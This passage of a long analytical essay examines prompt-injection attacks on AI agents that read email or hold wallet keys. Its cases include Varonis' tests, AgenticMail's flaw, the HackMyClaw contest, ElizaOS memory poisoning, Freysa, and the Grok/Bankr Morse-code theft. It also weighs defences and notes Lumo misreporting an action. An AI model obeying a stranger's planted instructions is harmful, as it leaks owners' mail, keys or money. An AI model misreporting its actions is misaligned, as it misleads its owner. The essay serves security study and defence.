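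Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from prompt injection because a believable request arrives through a normal channel and the agent acts before verifying who sent it. Varonis admits that the boundary is unclear, since a request for passwords is also an instruction. The distinction still matters for defence because a filter that looks for hidden commands would find nothing unusual in the email about the customer list. The same message would have been acceptable from a colleague, so the agent needed to know who had sent it.

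The two tests that Pinchy failed involved all three ingredients of the trifecta. Varonis does not report how many times it ran each test or give figures for its claim that the stricter instructions "measurably reduced" compromises. The tests therefore show that such failures happen, but not how often.

Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) reports similar results with smaller models. The journalist set up OpenClaw to summarise unread mail, then emailed it from an unfamiliar address to ask for bank details. A small Qwen3 model found a fake bank statement on the computer and sent it back. GPT-4o mini was equally compliant. GPT-5 Nano read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before going further. Two small Gemini models searched for the bank documents but would not delete files or run scripts without confirmation. Every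 model turned from summarising to the stranger's request, even those that then stopped.

### AgenticMail: full privileges on arrival

In AgenticMail, software that gives AI agents their own email addresses and phone numbers, an incoming message was enough to start a highly privileged session, whereas in the earlier cases the model had to make a mistake before a stranger gained anything from its privileges. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57495* (2026), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, when outside mail reached a particular inbox, the software resumed the operator's session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its permission checks switched off. It also put the sender's address, the subject and a preview of the message into the model's input. The agent could then run commands, change files and fetch web pages as the operator.

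The record rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10 and classifies it as missing authentication, an ordinary software error. Once the software had resumed the session, only the model's refusal to follow instructions in a stranger's message could protect the operator's computer. The record does not show how often the model would have followed such instructions.

Hardy could not find a faulty line in the Tymshare compiler, but the fault in AgenticMail is easy to locate. The developers had left out a check that the sender was the operator from the more powerful part of the software, although they had included one in the part that handled replies to questions the agent had asked its operator. They have since released corrected versions, and GitLab's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026), an advisory dated 18 June, describes the same omission. Such a check still depends on the mail system authenticating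 the "From" address, since anyone can put a false one there.

AgenticMail easily meets the trifecta's conditions, because an agent that can run any command has many ways to send data out. But the trifecta does not cover the most serious part of the flaw, because a stranger who can make the agent run commands on someone's computer can do much more than steal data.

### HackMyClaw: 6,000 messages and no leak

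A public contest in 2026 had a very different result. The software developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw assistant called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, and invited strangers to try to make it reveal the secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The prize eventually rose to $1,000.

Irarrázaval (2026) reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that after three days about 1,600 people had sent 4,000 emails, all without success. They posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages. Fiu's security instructions, about fifteen lines long, prohibited it from ever revealing the file or running commands because of an email. By the end, according to Willison (2026), there had been about 6,000 attempts and nobody had obtained the secret. The contest had cost $500 in model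 usage, and Google had suspended the account because of the volume of mail.

All three ingredients of the trifecta were present. hackmyclaw's contest page, *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), explains that Fiu could send email and that only its instructions prohibited it from replying without its owner's approval. The trifecta therefore identifies systems that can leak, but it does not predict how often they will.

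The contest was also easier to defend than a normal inbox. Critics objected that because the agent hardly ever replied, attackers could not tell whether an approach had nearly worked and so could not improve on it. Irarrázaval agrees that replies would have helped attackers, and considers a patient attacker with twenty exchanges more dangerous than one who sends twenty variations at once. The agent was also told not to reply, so a successful message had to overcome that instruction as well as the one protecting the secret.

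Fiu also detected that it was under attack. After a few hundred messages it began skipping emails as likely injections, and around the 500th it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. A normal mailbox may contain only one malicious message among hundreds of real ones. Fiu also had to protect only a single file, named in its instructions, and had little reason to share anything. Pinchy had to find information in a mailbox and help people who asked for it, which makes a dangerous request much harder to recognise.

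None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If they had been independent and equally good, this would suggest a success rate below about 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence. But the attempts were not independent and varied in quality, and the estimate does not cover better methods that nobody tried. Willison was surprised by the result and saw it as a sign that the developers' training against injection was working. He still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

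### What a low success rate means

Suppose each message has an independent chance p of hijacking an agent. The chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each message has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sends 500 has a chance of over 99%. Willison calls 99% protection a failing grade in security because an attacker, unlike a random fault, can keep trying until something works.

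Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which the success rate rose from 4.7% for a single strong attack to 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred. This is probably because nearly every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds after a few attempts.

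An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that protected Fiu's secret. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against it failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The model's success in the contest therefore does not show how well it would protect a different kind of assistant.

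Newer models are considerably more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios, a result from Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card*. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, and all 720 of the lab's attempts against three of Anthropic's newest models failed. Willison welcomed that result but wanted more independent confirmation.

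None of these scores is specific to email. Wu and colleagues did not test the newer models, so the success rates in their study probably overstate the danger to an assistant that uses one. But an attacker can write to many people. If the 2.0% rate applied to mailboxes, which nobody has shown, sending 15 messages to each of 10,000 people would compromise about 200 of them. An attacker who wanted one particular person's email would have much worse odds.

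Asking the owner to approve each action offers less protection than it seems to. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers were asked, while using Claude Code, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, whereas Claude Code's automatic check would have blocked 89% of such actions. People who have approved many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, and the same would probably happen with an email assistant that asked before every reply.

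Restricting where an assistant can send data does not depend on the model or its owner recognising an attack. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not prevent injection and makes the product less useful, so OpenAI recommends it only for people at higher risk. Email is harder to restrict because an assistant often needs to write to outsiders. Varonis suggests blocking messages to new correspondents or requiring approval for them. The owner might read these approval requests because they would be less frequent than requests to approve every action. But the restriction would not stop an attacker who had already exchanged a few harmless messages with the agent.

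## Assistants connected to encrypted mailboxes: Proton Bridge and Lumo Desktop

A language model cannot summarise ciphertext, so for now some program has to decrypt a message before an assistant can help with it. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, might one day change that. But Proton, the Swiss company that runs the encrypted email service Proton Mail, reports that in experiments with it a chatbot has taken more than a day to respond. What an attacker can gain depends on which program decrypts the message, and when.

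### Three ways to give an assistant encrypted mail

The riskiest way to connect an assistant to an encrypted mailbox is to let it read the file that holds the private key. This can happen unintentionally, because an assistant that can open files or run commands on its owner's computer may be able to read any key file there. If a stranger's message can make the assistant send out that file, the stranger gets the key and no longer needs the assistant. A passphrase makes a stolen key file useless to a thief who doesn't know it, but people often leave it off keys that programs have to use unattended.

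Another way is to keep the key in separate software or on a smart card and give the assistant a tool that decrypts or signs. The assistant submits a ciphertext and receives the text, or submits a text and receives a signature. It never receives the key, but anyone who can influence what it submits may be able to use the key. This arrangement is therefore the closest to the oracle of cryptography textbooks. One advantage for the defender is that every use of the key begins with a request, so the software behind the tool can inspect the ciphertext, record the request, ask the owner for approval or refuse. For example, it could follow Thunderbird's rule and automatically decrypt a message only if encryption is the outermost layer.

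In the remaining arrangement, other software decrypts the mail before the assistant reads it as ordinary text. The assistant might request the latest message from Alice, for example. The private key was already used to decrypt that message, perhaps months earlier, so there is no decryption request for the software or the owner to refuse. The owner can still stop the assistant from reading or sending mail, but by then the key is no longer involved. The same applies to an assistant connected to the mail server behind an encryption gateway, such as CipherMail's.

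An assistant with this kind of access never handles the key, but it can expose more than a covert content attack can, because the attacker doesn't need to have captured any ciphertext.

The assistant may also be unable to tell which messages arrived encrypted. A mail program can follow the rule in *RFC 9787* on quoting encrypted mail because it decrypts the mail itself. An assistant that receives plain text can follow the rule only if the decrypting program marks which messages were encrypted.

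Similarly, if the software that sends the owner's mail also signs it, an assistant that can send a message gets the owner's signature without requesting it.

### Proton Mail Bridge

Proton Mail is a good example of the last arrangement, because its design leaves an assistant few other ways to read a customer's mail. Considus' *Proton Bridge MCP, AI access to Proton Mail that stays local* (2026), the announcement of a free tool for connecting assistants to Proton Mail, points out that Proton has no programming interface for a customer's inbox. Proton's customers pay for a service that can't read their mail, and a provider that could give an assistant readable mail could also read it.

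Proton Mail Bridge lets customers with paid accounts use their encrypted mailboxes in ordinary mail programs, and Apple Mail and Thunderbird have worked with it for years. Bridge runs on the customer's own computer, where it holds the private keys, decrypts incoming mail and offers the result to other programs through IMAP, the standard protocol for reading a mailbox. It also encrypts outgoing mail before it leaves the computer. Considus observes that any other program that can use IMAP can read the mail too.

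A program needs a username and password from Bridge to connect, but Bridge uses them to check the program, not individual messages. Once the owner has given an assistant the password, Bridge treats the assistant like any other mail program. According to SourceForge's listing, *Proton Mail Bridge*, Bridge keeps running after the user closes its window and can start automatically with the computer. This is another case of ambient authority, and it extends to every program the owner connects.

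Proton has published Bridge's source code and reports that the program passed an independent security audit. This is good evidence about how Bridge protects keys, but it has little bearing on the danger from an assistant, because Bridge can work correctly and still pass a decrypted email to an assistant that an attacker has manipulated.

### The Considus server

On 25 July 2026, Considus announced an MCP server that runs beside Bridge. Proton has no part in it. An assistant can use the server to search and read mail in every folder, extract text from PDF attachments, file messages, and write and send replies.

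Bob's mail stays on his computer only if the assistant's model runs there too. Considus presents the server as a way to use an assistant without sharing mail with anyone, because the server communicates only with Bridge on the same computer. That is true of the server itself, but it passes messages to an assistant, and the best-known assistants run on their makers' computers. Glama's *Proton Mail Bridge Client* describes another MCP server built on Bridge, which comes with a setup program for Claude Desktop, an application whose models run on remote machines. If Bob uses an assistant like that, emails that Proton cannot read go to another company as part of the conversation.

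The developer of the Considus server, who gives only the name Mark, has written an unusually frank account of what the server can and cannot prevent. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) opens by admitting that Mark could not solve the underlying problem, then describes ways to limit what an injected instruction can do.

The weakest defence is the label that the server adds to text extracted from an attachment, marking it as untrusted. The author compares this label to a "no junk mail" sticker, which works only on people already willing to comply.

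A stronger defence is to withhold tools from the assistant. The server has three modes. In "readonly" mode, the assistant has no tool that can change mail or files. In "organise" mode, it can file messages and write drafts but has no tool for sending. "Full" mode includes every tool. The author prefers withholding tools to refusing requests when the assistant makes them, because a refusal becomes part of the conversation and a model may be argued out of it, but it cannot use a tool it does not have.

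The most original defence restricts who the assistant can write to. The server records where it saw each address. An address that has appeared in a message header, as sender, recipient or reply address, counts as a real correspondent, and the assistant may write to it. If an address has appeared only in a message body or an attachment, the server blocks all mail to it. The model has no part in this decision, so manipulating the model doesn't help an attacker. To allow such an address, the owner has to add it to a configuration file.

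The rule would stop the author's example, a message that tells the assistant to forward all the invoices to an address in the text. It would not have helped Pinchy, the assistant in Varonis' tests, because the strangers' addresses were in the headers, so the rule would have treated them as correspondents. The permission works a little like one of Hardy's capabilities, except that strangers can give themselves one by sending a message.

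Considus' *How Proton Bridge MCP treats your mail*, the product's security page, lists further gaps. The server refuses an address only if the assistant has read a message containing it during the current session, so the rule doesn't cover addresses from elsewhere. An attacker can also make the server accept an address by getting it into a header. Considus calls the rule a "strong backstop" and regards only two controls as hard limits, the owner's configured lists of addresses from which mail may go out and of approved recipients. Considus says no assistant can reach these lists, but that is true only if the assistant has no other tool that can edit files.

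Thirteen of the server's tools also require confirmation, including all those that send mail or delete something. The assistant is supposed to show the owner what it is about to do, then repeat the request with a flag stating that the owner has agreed. In the July announcement, the author called this "a confirmation you can't talk it out of". Twelve days later the description had changed to a speed bump, because an assistant that an attacker had fully persuaded could set the flag itself. The later description is right, because the flag records only the model's report that the owner has agreed, and the attacker is trying to influence the model.

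Several smaller precautions block methods that earlier attacks used. The server never opens a web link from a message, even to unsubscribe from a mailing list, so it cannot leak text through web requests as mail programs did in EFAIL. It can attach files from only one folder unless the owner allows more, which keeps a key file stored elsewhere out of outgoing mail. It can report whether the receiving mail server authenticated the sender's domain, which Pinchy could have used when a stranger claimed to be the team leader. It also logs everything it changes and everything it refuses, with recipients and subjects but without the text of messages. The log may be the owner's only way to discover a leak.

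These precautions apply only to the server's own tools. If the same assistant has a web browser, or another MCP server that can send data out, Considus can't control what leaves by that route. Willison described this problem with assistants that people assemble for themselves. The account is also the author's own description of the design, and it doesn't measure how well the defences withstand attack.

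None of the defences concerns decryption, and none could, because Bridge decrypts each message before the Considus server receives it. The server can limit what happens to the text afterwards, but only Bridge could refuse to decrypt a suspicious message or check whether a stranger has re-sent Alice's old letter to Bob.

### Lumo Desktop

Proton's own assistant, Lumo, originally had no access to its customers' mail. One customer complained about this in *Feature Request*, a post on Proton's feedback site. The customer wanted help with correspondence without granting access to the whole mailbox, and suggested a private address to which users could forward selected conversations. This would have been close to Hardy's remedy, because forwarding a conversation would have identified the material and given permission to read it in a single step. Lumo would still have been unable to read the rest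 of the mailbox.

Lumo Desktop, which Proton released for Windows, macOS and Linux on 17 November 2026, connects Lumo to the mailbox instead. *Proton's Lumo is Finally Useful* (Rudra, 2026) describes setting it up on a Linux computer. The user installs Bridge, signs in and copies the mailbox details into Lumo. Bridge took a long time to synchronise the mail. Lumo then searched two weeks of messages, picked out the press releases and summarised them well, all without needing access to a key.

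Besides mail, Goodtech's *Proton lance Lumo Desktop sur Linux, Windows et macOS avec support MCP* lists connections to local files, shell commands (text commands that control the computer), web content, Google Drive and the work-tracking service Jira. Users can also add their own MCP servers. Belfiore's *On a ouvert nos fichiers et nos mails à l'IA de Proton* (2026) reports that the mail connection requires both a paid Proton Mail account and a Lumo Plus subscription.

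These connections can combine two of the arrangements on one computer. Lumo reads decrypted mail through Bridge without seeing a key, but its file and shell connections may let it read other keys that the owner keeps as ordinary files. A user who enables all these connections gives one model all three ingredients of Willison's trifecta.

Lumo told Rudra that it could list, search, draft and send messages, but could not read attachments or manage folders. This is Lumo's own description, and Rudra tested the mail connection with a summary, not by sending a message. Lumo also misreported one of its actions in the same review. When Rudra changed a scheduled task, Lumo reported that it had replaced the old one, but both were still active. Lumo plausibly can send mail, since Bridge supports sending. Its claim that it cannot read attachments would matter more for security, because attachments can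 also contain text from strangers, and it would be better to confirm that claim through documentation or a test.

Attackers have usually had to wait for the user to run the assistant, as in EchoLeak, where the employee had to use Copilot. Scheduled tasks remove that wait. Goodtech shows a Lumo task that summarises important Proton Mail messages every morning at eight. Such a task reads new mail at a predictable time, whether or not the owner is at the computer. If it can only write a summary for the owner, a stranger may be able to falsify the summary but has no obvious way to receive anything. The danger is greater if the task can also send mail, run commands or fetch web pages.

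According to EconoTimes' *Proton Launches Lumo Desktop With Local File and Task Controls*, users can approve or block Lumo's actions, and scheduled tasks can have their own permission settings. An owner could therefore let Lumo send mail during a conversation but not during the morning summary. This is useful because nobody may be there to answer an approval request when the summary runs. But the model reads both Alice's letter and a stranger's message in the same inbox, and a permission for the whole mail connection does not distinguish between them.

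Proton may be planning to go further, with a Lumo agent that works inside Proton Mail itself. Belfiore (2026) reported in August, in *Proton Mail dopé à l'IA*, that someone had found signs of the agent in Proton's public code. Belfiore checked several of the code changes and thought the claim was right. The agent could act on the mailbox and change settings and filters, with confirmations. A filter keeps affecting mail long after the conversation that created it, so an owner who approved one by mistake might not notice the consequences for some time.

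### What reaches Proton's servers

Bridge decrypts the mail on the user's computer, but the language model runs elsewhere. Rudra describes Lumo Desktop as the existing web application in a new window, with added parts that interact with the computer. Proton's explanations of Lumo's security predate the desktop version, but unless Proton has changed the design, they also describe what happens to an email that Lumo reads.

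According to Proton, the user's device encrypts each request for the language-model server, much as a mail program encrypts an OpenPGP message for its recipient. Proton's other systems pass the encrypted request along but cannot read it. The model server decrypts the conversation with its own private key, processes it as ordinary text and sends back an encrypted answer.

The server does not retain earlier requests, so the user's device sends the entire conversation again with every new message. If Lumo has retrieved one of Alice's letters, Bob's device presumably sends that letter to the server again each time he asks another question in the conversation.

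Proton acknowledges that this is not end-to-end encryption as people normally understand it, and calls it "user-to-Lumo" encryption. Its shorter public description, *AI that keeps your conversations private*, is less careful. It promises that "not even Proton can read" a user's chats, then explains that the server temporarily decrypts each message to process it. The promise holds for the saved history, which Proton stores in a form that only the user's password can unlock, but not for messages while the model is processing them.

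So an email that Proton could not read in the mailbox becomes readable on a Proton server when its owner asks Lumo about it. Proton promises not to log the text or train models on it, and nothing in these sources suggests that it breaks that promise. But Proton Mail's encryption is supposed to protect an email even if someone breaks into the company's servers or compels it to cooperate. A policy against keeping logs protects the email only if the server follows the policy, and it would not stop an intruder from reading the text while the server processes it. Users can inspect the application's published code to see what it sends, but they cannot check what happens on the server.

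Lumo may still be the better choice of assistant because the mail stays with Proton. A customer who connects another company's assistant to Bridge has to trust both companies.

### Services that keep assistants out

StartMail, a private email provider, takes the opposite position in *Our approach to AI*, which it updated in November 2026. It says customers' emails, attachments, contacts and account information will remain "100% off-limits to AI". StartMail uses AI to help develop software and find weaknesses in its code, and support staff use it to update help articles, but it gives these systems no access to anyone's inbox. The company has no chatbot for customers.

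This policy rules out a confused deputy inside StartMail's own service, because no assistant there has access to mail. It also rules out the summaries and searches that Rudra found useful. But a provider's policy cannot stop customers from giving an assistant messages that are readable on their own computers. The Considus server let Proton customers do this when Proton itself had not built an assistant that could read mail.

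A provider's policy also cannot protect emails that its customers send to other people. Suppose Alice chooses StartMail because she wants no AI near her email, and sends an encrypted message to Bob's Proton address. If Bob has connected Lumo to his mailbox, Lumo can read the message as soon as Bridge has decrypted it. Alice does not know about the assistant and has no way to refuse. Her encryption protects the message on its way to Bob, who then decides which programs may read it. Bob could also let ordinary mail programs read his email, but they sent data out through design features and faults that developers could find and close. An assistant may choose what to send based on what it reads in a stranger's message.

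### A key that an agent gave away

In *Nothing to See Here* (August 2026), Jesus Padilla Soqui describes an attack that the security company Straiker tested on Google's Antigravity, a platform for AI agents. The owner asked the agent to check recent emails and deal with them. One email that looked like a routine request for a company backup led the agent to collect private keys from the owner's computer and upload them to a server the attacker controlled. The owner had approved an action, but the approval request did not show what the action would do.

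Straiker found the problem in June and reported it to Google in July. Google classed the report as a duplicate, which suggests somebody else had already reported the flaw. Straiker sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

The stolen files were SSH keys and keys in PEM, a general format for storing cryptographic material. Padilla Soqui warns that an attacker could use them for remote access or to sign documents in the organisation's name, but does not report doing either or identify any of them as an email key. The attack is therefore evidence that an email can cause an agent to hand over private keys, but not that an agent will decrypt or sign mail for a stranger.

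Disconnecting the agent does not help after a theft like this one, because the attacker has a copy of the keys. If an assistant has only misused a key through a tool, or passed on text from Bridge, disconnecting it ends the misuse immediately. A smart card would have prevented the theft, but it cannot protect a mailbox that another program has already decrypted.

### No direct demonstration among the published attacks

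None of the attacks described so far used an assistant as a decryption or signing oracle for OpenPGP or S/MIME. Wu and colleagues' agents and Pinchy worked with mailboxes that were already readable, and Straiker's agent copied keys without using them. In a direct demonstration, a stranger's message would have to cause the assistant to have a ciphertext decrypted or a chosen text signed, and the result would have to reach the stranger.

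The lack of such a demonstration is not very reassuring for an assistant connected through Bridge. Bridge gives the assistant the same kind of text as an unencrypted mailbox would, so the results from unencrypted mailboxes apply directly. A model that would send a stranger one of its owner's Gmail messages would be expected to do the same with a decrypted Proton message unless instructed otherwise, and the attacker would not need an oracle to get it.

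There is less evidence about assistants that have to call a separate tool to decrypt or sign. Researchers have misled assistants into sending mail, running commands and copying keys, so they could plausibly mislead one into calling such a tool. But the tool would receive a specific request each time, and its developers could set rules for refusing requests. An attack's success rate would depend on those rules as well as on the model.

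## Agents that sign: evidence from cryptocurrency wallets

Text from strangers has already led language-model agents to sign transactions, using the keys to cryptocurrency wallets rather than email keys. These signatures move money, so researchers can see immediately whether an attack has worked.

A cryptocurrency account has a key pair, as an OpenPGP user does. To make a payment, the owner signs a transaction that specifies the recipient and the amount. The network's computers check the signature with the public key and record the payment in a public ledger, the blockchain. They do not check who or what prompted the signature, and afterwards only the recipient can return the money.

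A wallet agent connects a language model to a tool that holds the private key. When the owner asks it to pay someone, the model writes a structured request with an amount, an address and a network. The tool then builds, signs and sends the transaction, and the model never receives the key. An email assistant that requests signatures from separate software would work the same way.

### ElizaOS and its shared memory

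*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, describes attacks on agents built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for bots that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. The researchers gave an agent an Ethereum wallet and an account on X, and told it to post and to answer replies. One reply asked for a transfer of 0.001 ether, and the agent made it, first on a test network and then with real money. The wallet tool never showed the model the private key, but it signed the transfers the model requested.

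The researchers stopped this attack by marking replies as data and warning the model about instructions in them. The same defence failed when they planted text in the agent's memory. ElizaOS stores its conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database and adds recent entries to the model's input. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message containing an invented record of earlier exchanges about payments. The agent answered only the harmless question at the end, but ElizaOS saved the whole message. When a user on X later requested a transfer on the test network, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address instead of the one the user had given.

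This user had asked for a payment, so a check for a payment request would have passed. A mailbox has a similar weakness because strangers can add messages to it, and an assistant may consult those messages months later.

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of simulated cryptocurrency tasks to measure the problem. The latest version of their study, from a 2026 conference, has 166 tasks and 685 attacks. The largest group is 390 attacks on multi-step trading tasks. The table shows how often these 390 attacks succeeded when the planted text was in data the agent retrieved and when it was in the agent's memory. "Confirm" means the agent was instructed to get the user's confirmation before any transaction.

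| Model | Retrieved data, basic instructions | Retrieved data, "confirm" | Memory, basic instructions | Memory, "confirm" | Tasks completed without an attack, basic → "confirm" (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 11.3% | 94.6% | 54.4% | 68 → 2 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 4.1% | 96.2% | 43.9% | 68 → 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75.1% | 10.8% | 78.7% | 44.9% | 53 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 35.9% | 74 → 61 |

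Sonnet 3.7 resisted nearly every attack through retrieved data but followed most of the planted memories. The last column shows that the instruction to confirm worked partly by stopping the agents from doing anything, presumably because the test had no user to answer them.

The memory figures need some caution because the benchmark inserted the planted text directly. They show what happens once an attacker has reached the memory, not how often an attacker would reach it. For attacks in retrieved data, the researchers also used a conspicuous "important message" wrapper, which a well-trained model may recognise more easily than a plain record of past actions.

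Prompt-injection detectors helped little. The best of the three that Patlan and colleagues tried, PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the planted memories. Another, DataSentinel, was hardly better than no detector and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. Patlan and colleagues suggest that the detectors look for commands, whereas a false memory resembles a record of something the agent has already done.

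Further training worked much better than security instructions. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on about 5,200 examples, some of which contained planted memories. Across 121 attacks on single-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, compared with 55.4% for security instructions alone. The trained model also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before. But the training examples contained the same kind of attack as the test, and nobody tried to design a new attack against the trained model.

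All four models in the table are now old, and the study did not test newer models that resist prompt injection better in other settings.

### Freysa

An earlier public contest shows how a model can break a rule without being persuaded to abandon it. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa put it in charge of a prize fund, instructed it never to release the money, and invited people to persuade it to do so. Players paid for each message, and the fees increased the prize. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won. By then a message cost about $450.

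According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the winner convinced the model that the function for paying out the prize was also needed to accept incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called the function to accept the donation, which paid out the whole fund. The winner did not argue against the ban on releasing money, but the ban protected the fund only as long as the model understood which action released it. Likewise, an email agent told never to sign a commitment could follow that rule only if it recognised commitments.

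HackMyClaw's agent withstood about 6,000 messages, but its attackers had less information than Freysa's attackers did. They received almost no replies, whereas anyone could inspect Freysa's instructions and source code, as Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent*. Freysa also ran on a model from 2024 or earlier.

### Two payments in 2026

In May 2026 someone took tokens worth about $174,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Grok's only part in the transfer was writing a post. The payment went through Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency orders posted on X and creates a wallet for every X account that uses it.

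BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a membership token, which unlocked Bankr's full transfer features. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* traces the rest of the attack from public posts. The attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code, Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr carried out the order it contained.

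Bankr confirmed in a statement that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the instruction. Bankr denied holding the wallet's keys and said that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". But the attacker never controlled Grok's account and only influenced one of its replies. Bankr could correctly identify the account that posted the order without knowing whether anyone at xAI wanted the payment. The operating system at Tymshare made the same kind of check before it let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

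The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) reports that Bankr's developers had already cut Grok off in March 2025, after Grok used the service to issue 17 tokens. That block was evidently no longer effective fourteen months later. ThreatCluster's *AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, an aggregator's summary, reports that the attacker returned 80% of the money after being identified. If so, the recovery depended on identifying the attacker, because the network could not reverse the payment.

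In the other case, a user made a plain request for money. In February 2026 the developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet and an X account. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. ForkLog quotes a message from another user asking for 4 SOL, about $310, to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent all of its LOBSTAR tokens and later posted that it had meant to send only a few dollars.

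BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) puts the tokens' nominal value at $250,000 to $450,000, but they would have fetched only about $40,000 because there were few buyers. It also reports Pash's explanation that the agent had lost its conversation state after a crash. The stranger had not asked for the whole holding, so this was mainly a malfunction rather than a successful theft by injection. Still, the stranger's message set off the payment, and the signature on it was valid.

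### Limits on amounts and recipients

A wallet can enforce limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. A cap on each payment would have limited the loss from Lobstar Wilde's mistake, whatever caused it, and a fixed list of recipients would have stopped the ElizaOS agent from paying the attacker. Patlan and colleagues point out that such a list is impractical for people who often pay new addresses, and that it fails if an attacker can edit it.

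In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested such limits in 260 scripted scenarios in which a misled agent might propose a harmful transaction. Lists of permitted recipients and actions prevented 71.4% of the 140 harmful ones. Simulating each transaction and checking the result before signing prevented only 57.9%, because an attacker could change the conditions between the check and the payment. Ghosh's system makes the wallet check the result again as the transaction executes and cancel the transaction if the result is worse than the owner's rules allow. It prevented 93.6% of harmful transactions and let 97.5% of harmless ones through.

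The nine failures were slow drains, in which an agent made 20 to 30 trades that were each acceptable. Only a $5,000 budget for the whole session limited the losses, the largest of which was $4,760. These rates apply to scenarios that Ghosh designed, but the slow drains show why a limit has to cover the total as well as each payment.

Ghosh's system does not cover signatures that authorise a payment without being transactions themselves. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies these signatures, which are closer to signed letters because someone else decides when to use them. In the paper's example, a person lets a shopping agent pay a coffee merchant up to $25 by Friday. The wallet is asked to sign a document with the right merchant, amount and date. But the date only limits when the merchant can submit the document. Once submitted, it creates an allowance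 that never expires and that the merchant can send to any address. A thief who steals the merchant's key a month later can take the money.

You and colleagues therefore ask what anyone holding the signed document could do with it. Let Y be the set of approved recipients, κ the most the owner will pay in total, and t₀ to t₁ the permitted period. For every series of payments that the document makes possible, with recipients rᵢ, amounts vᵢ and times τᵢ, three conditions must hold:

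rᵢ ∈ Y for every payment

t₀ ≤ τᵢ ≤ t₁ for every payment

v₁ + v₂ + … ≤ κ

The network and currency must match too. The researchers generated 2,130 signed documents, attacked them, and found that 1,680 permitted more than the owner had approved. Of those, 265 passed both a check of the displayed details and expiry date and a check against a list of addresses. A program that applied the conditions above rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. The same team wrote the program and most of the attacks, but a separate automated search of a sample also found no violation among the documents the program had accepted.

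An agent can choose badly even within perfect limits. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) tested a shopping agent that used Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed mandates record what a buyer has approved. Planted text changed how the agent ranked products every time. A buyer could then approve and properly sign for a product that an attacker had promoted.

### What carries over to email

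The wallet cases are good evidence that hiding a key from a model does not prevent misuse of the key. The success rates in those cases apply less well to email, because an email signing tool could have different rules for refusing requests.

A bad payment costs the owner money as soon as the network accepts it, and the public ledger records it, whereas a signed email does nothing until someone relies on it. The owner can warn people before then, but only if the owner knows about the message. An attacker can keep it private for a year and then show it to one person, as with the signatures that Müller and colleagues obtained through quoted replies.

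Two of the three conditions for payments have rough equivalents in email. The signed text can name its recipient, as Davis proposed, and could also include an expiry date. But a blockchain rejects a payment that breaks the signed terms, whereas the terms of a signed email work only if the reader notices and respects them. A signed payment order can also usually take effect only once, while anyone who has a signed email can show it to any number of people. A list of permitted recipients limits where the agent sends the email, but it doesn't stop those recipients from forwarding it.

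A wallet's cap on total spending has no equivalent for signed email, because software cannot add up what an owner has conceded in a series of emails the way it adds up payments. An email saying "The deal is off" contains no amount to count toward a cap, but it may cost the owner more than any payment they would allow.

Limits would work better if the agent could sign only messages with a fixed form. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, recommends that a wallet agent state its intention in a structured format, with fields for the asset, amount, destination and deadline, which other software can check. An email tool could similarly sign only receipts or meeting acceptances built from a template. Free text, which is most of what an assistant could write, would go unsigned, but few of those messages need a signature.

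### What an agent's signature proves

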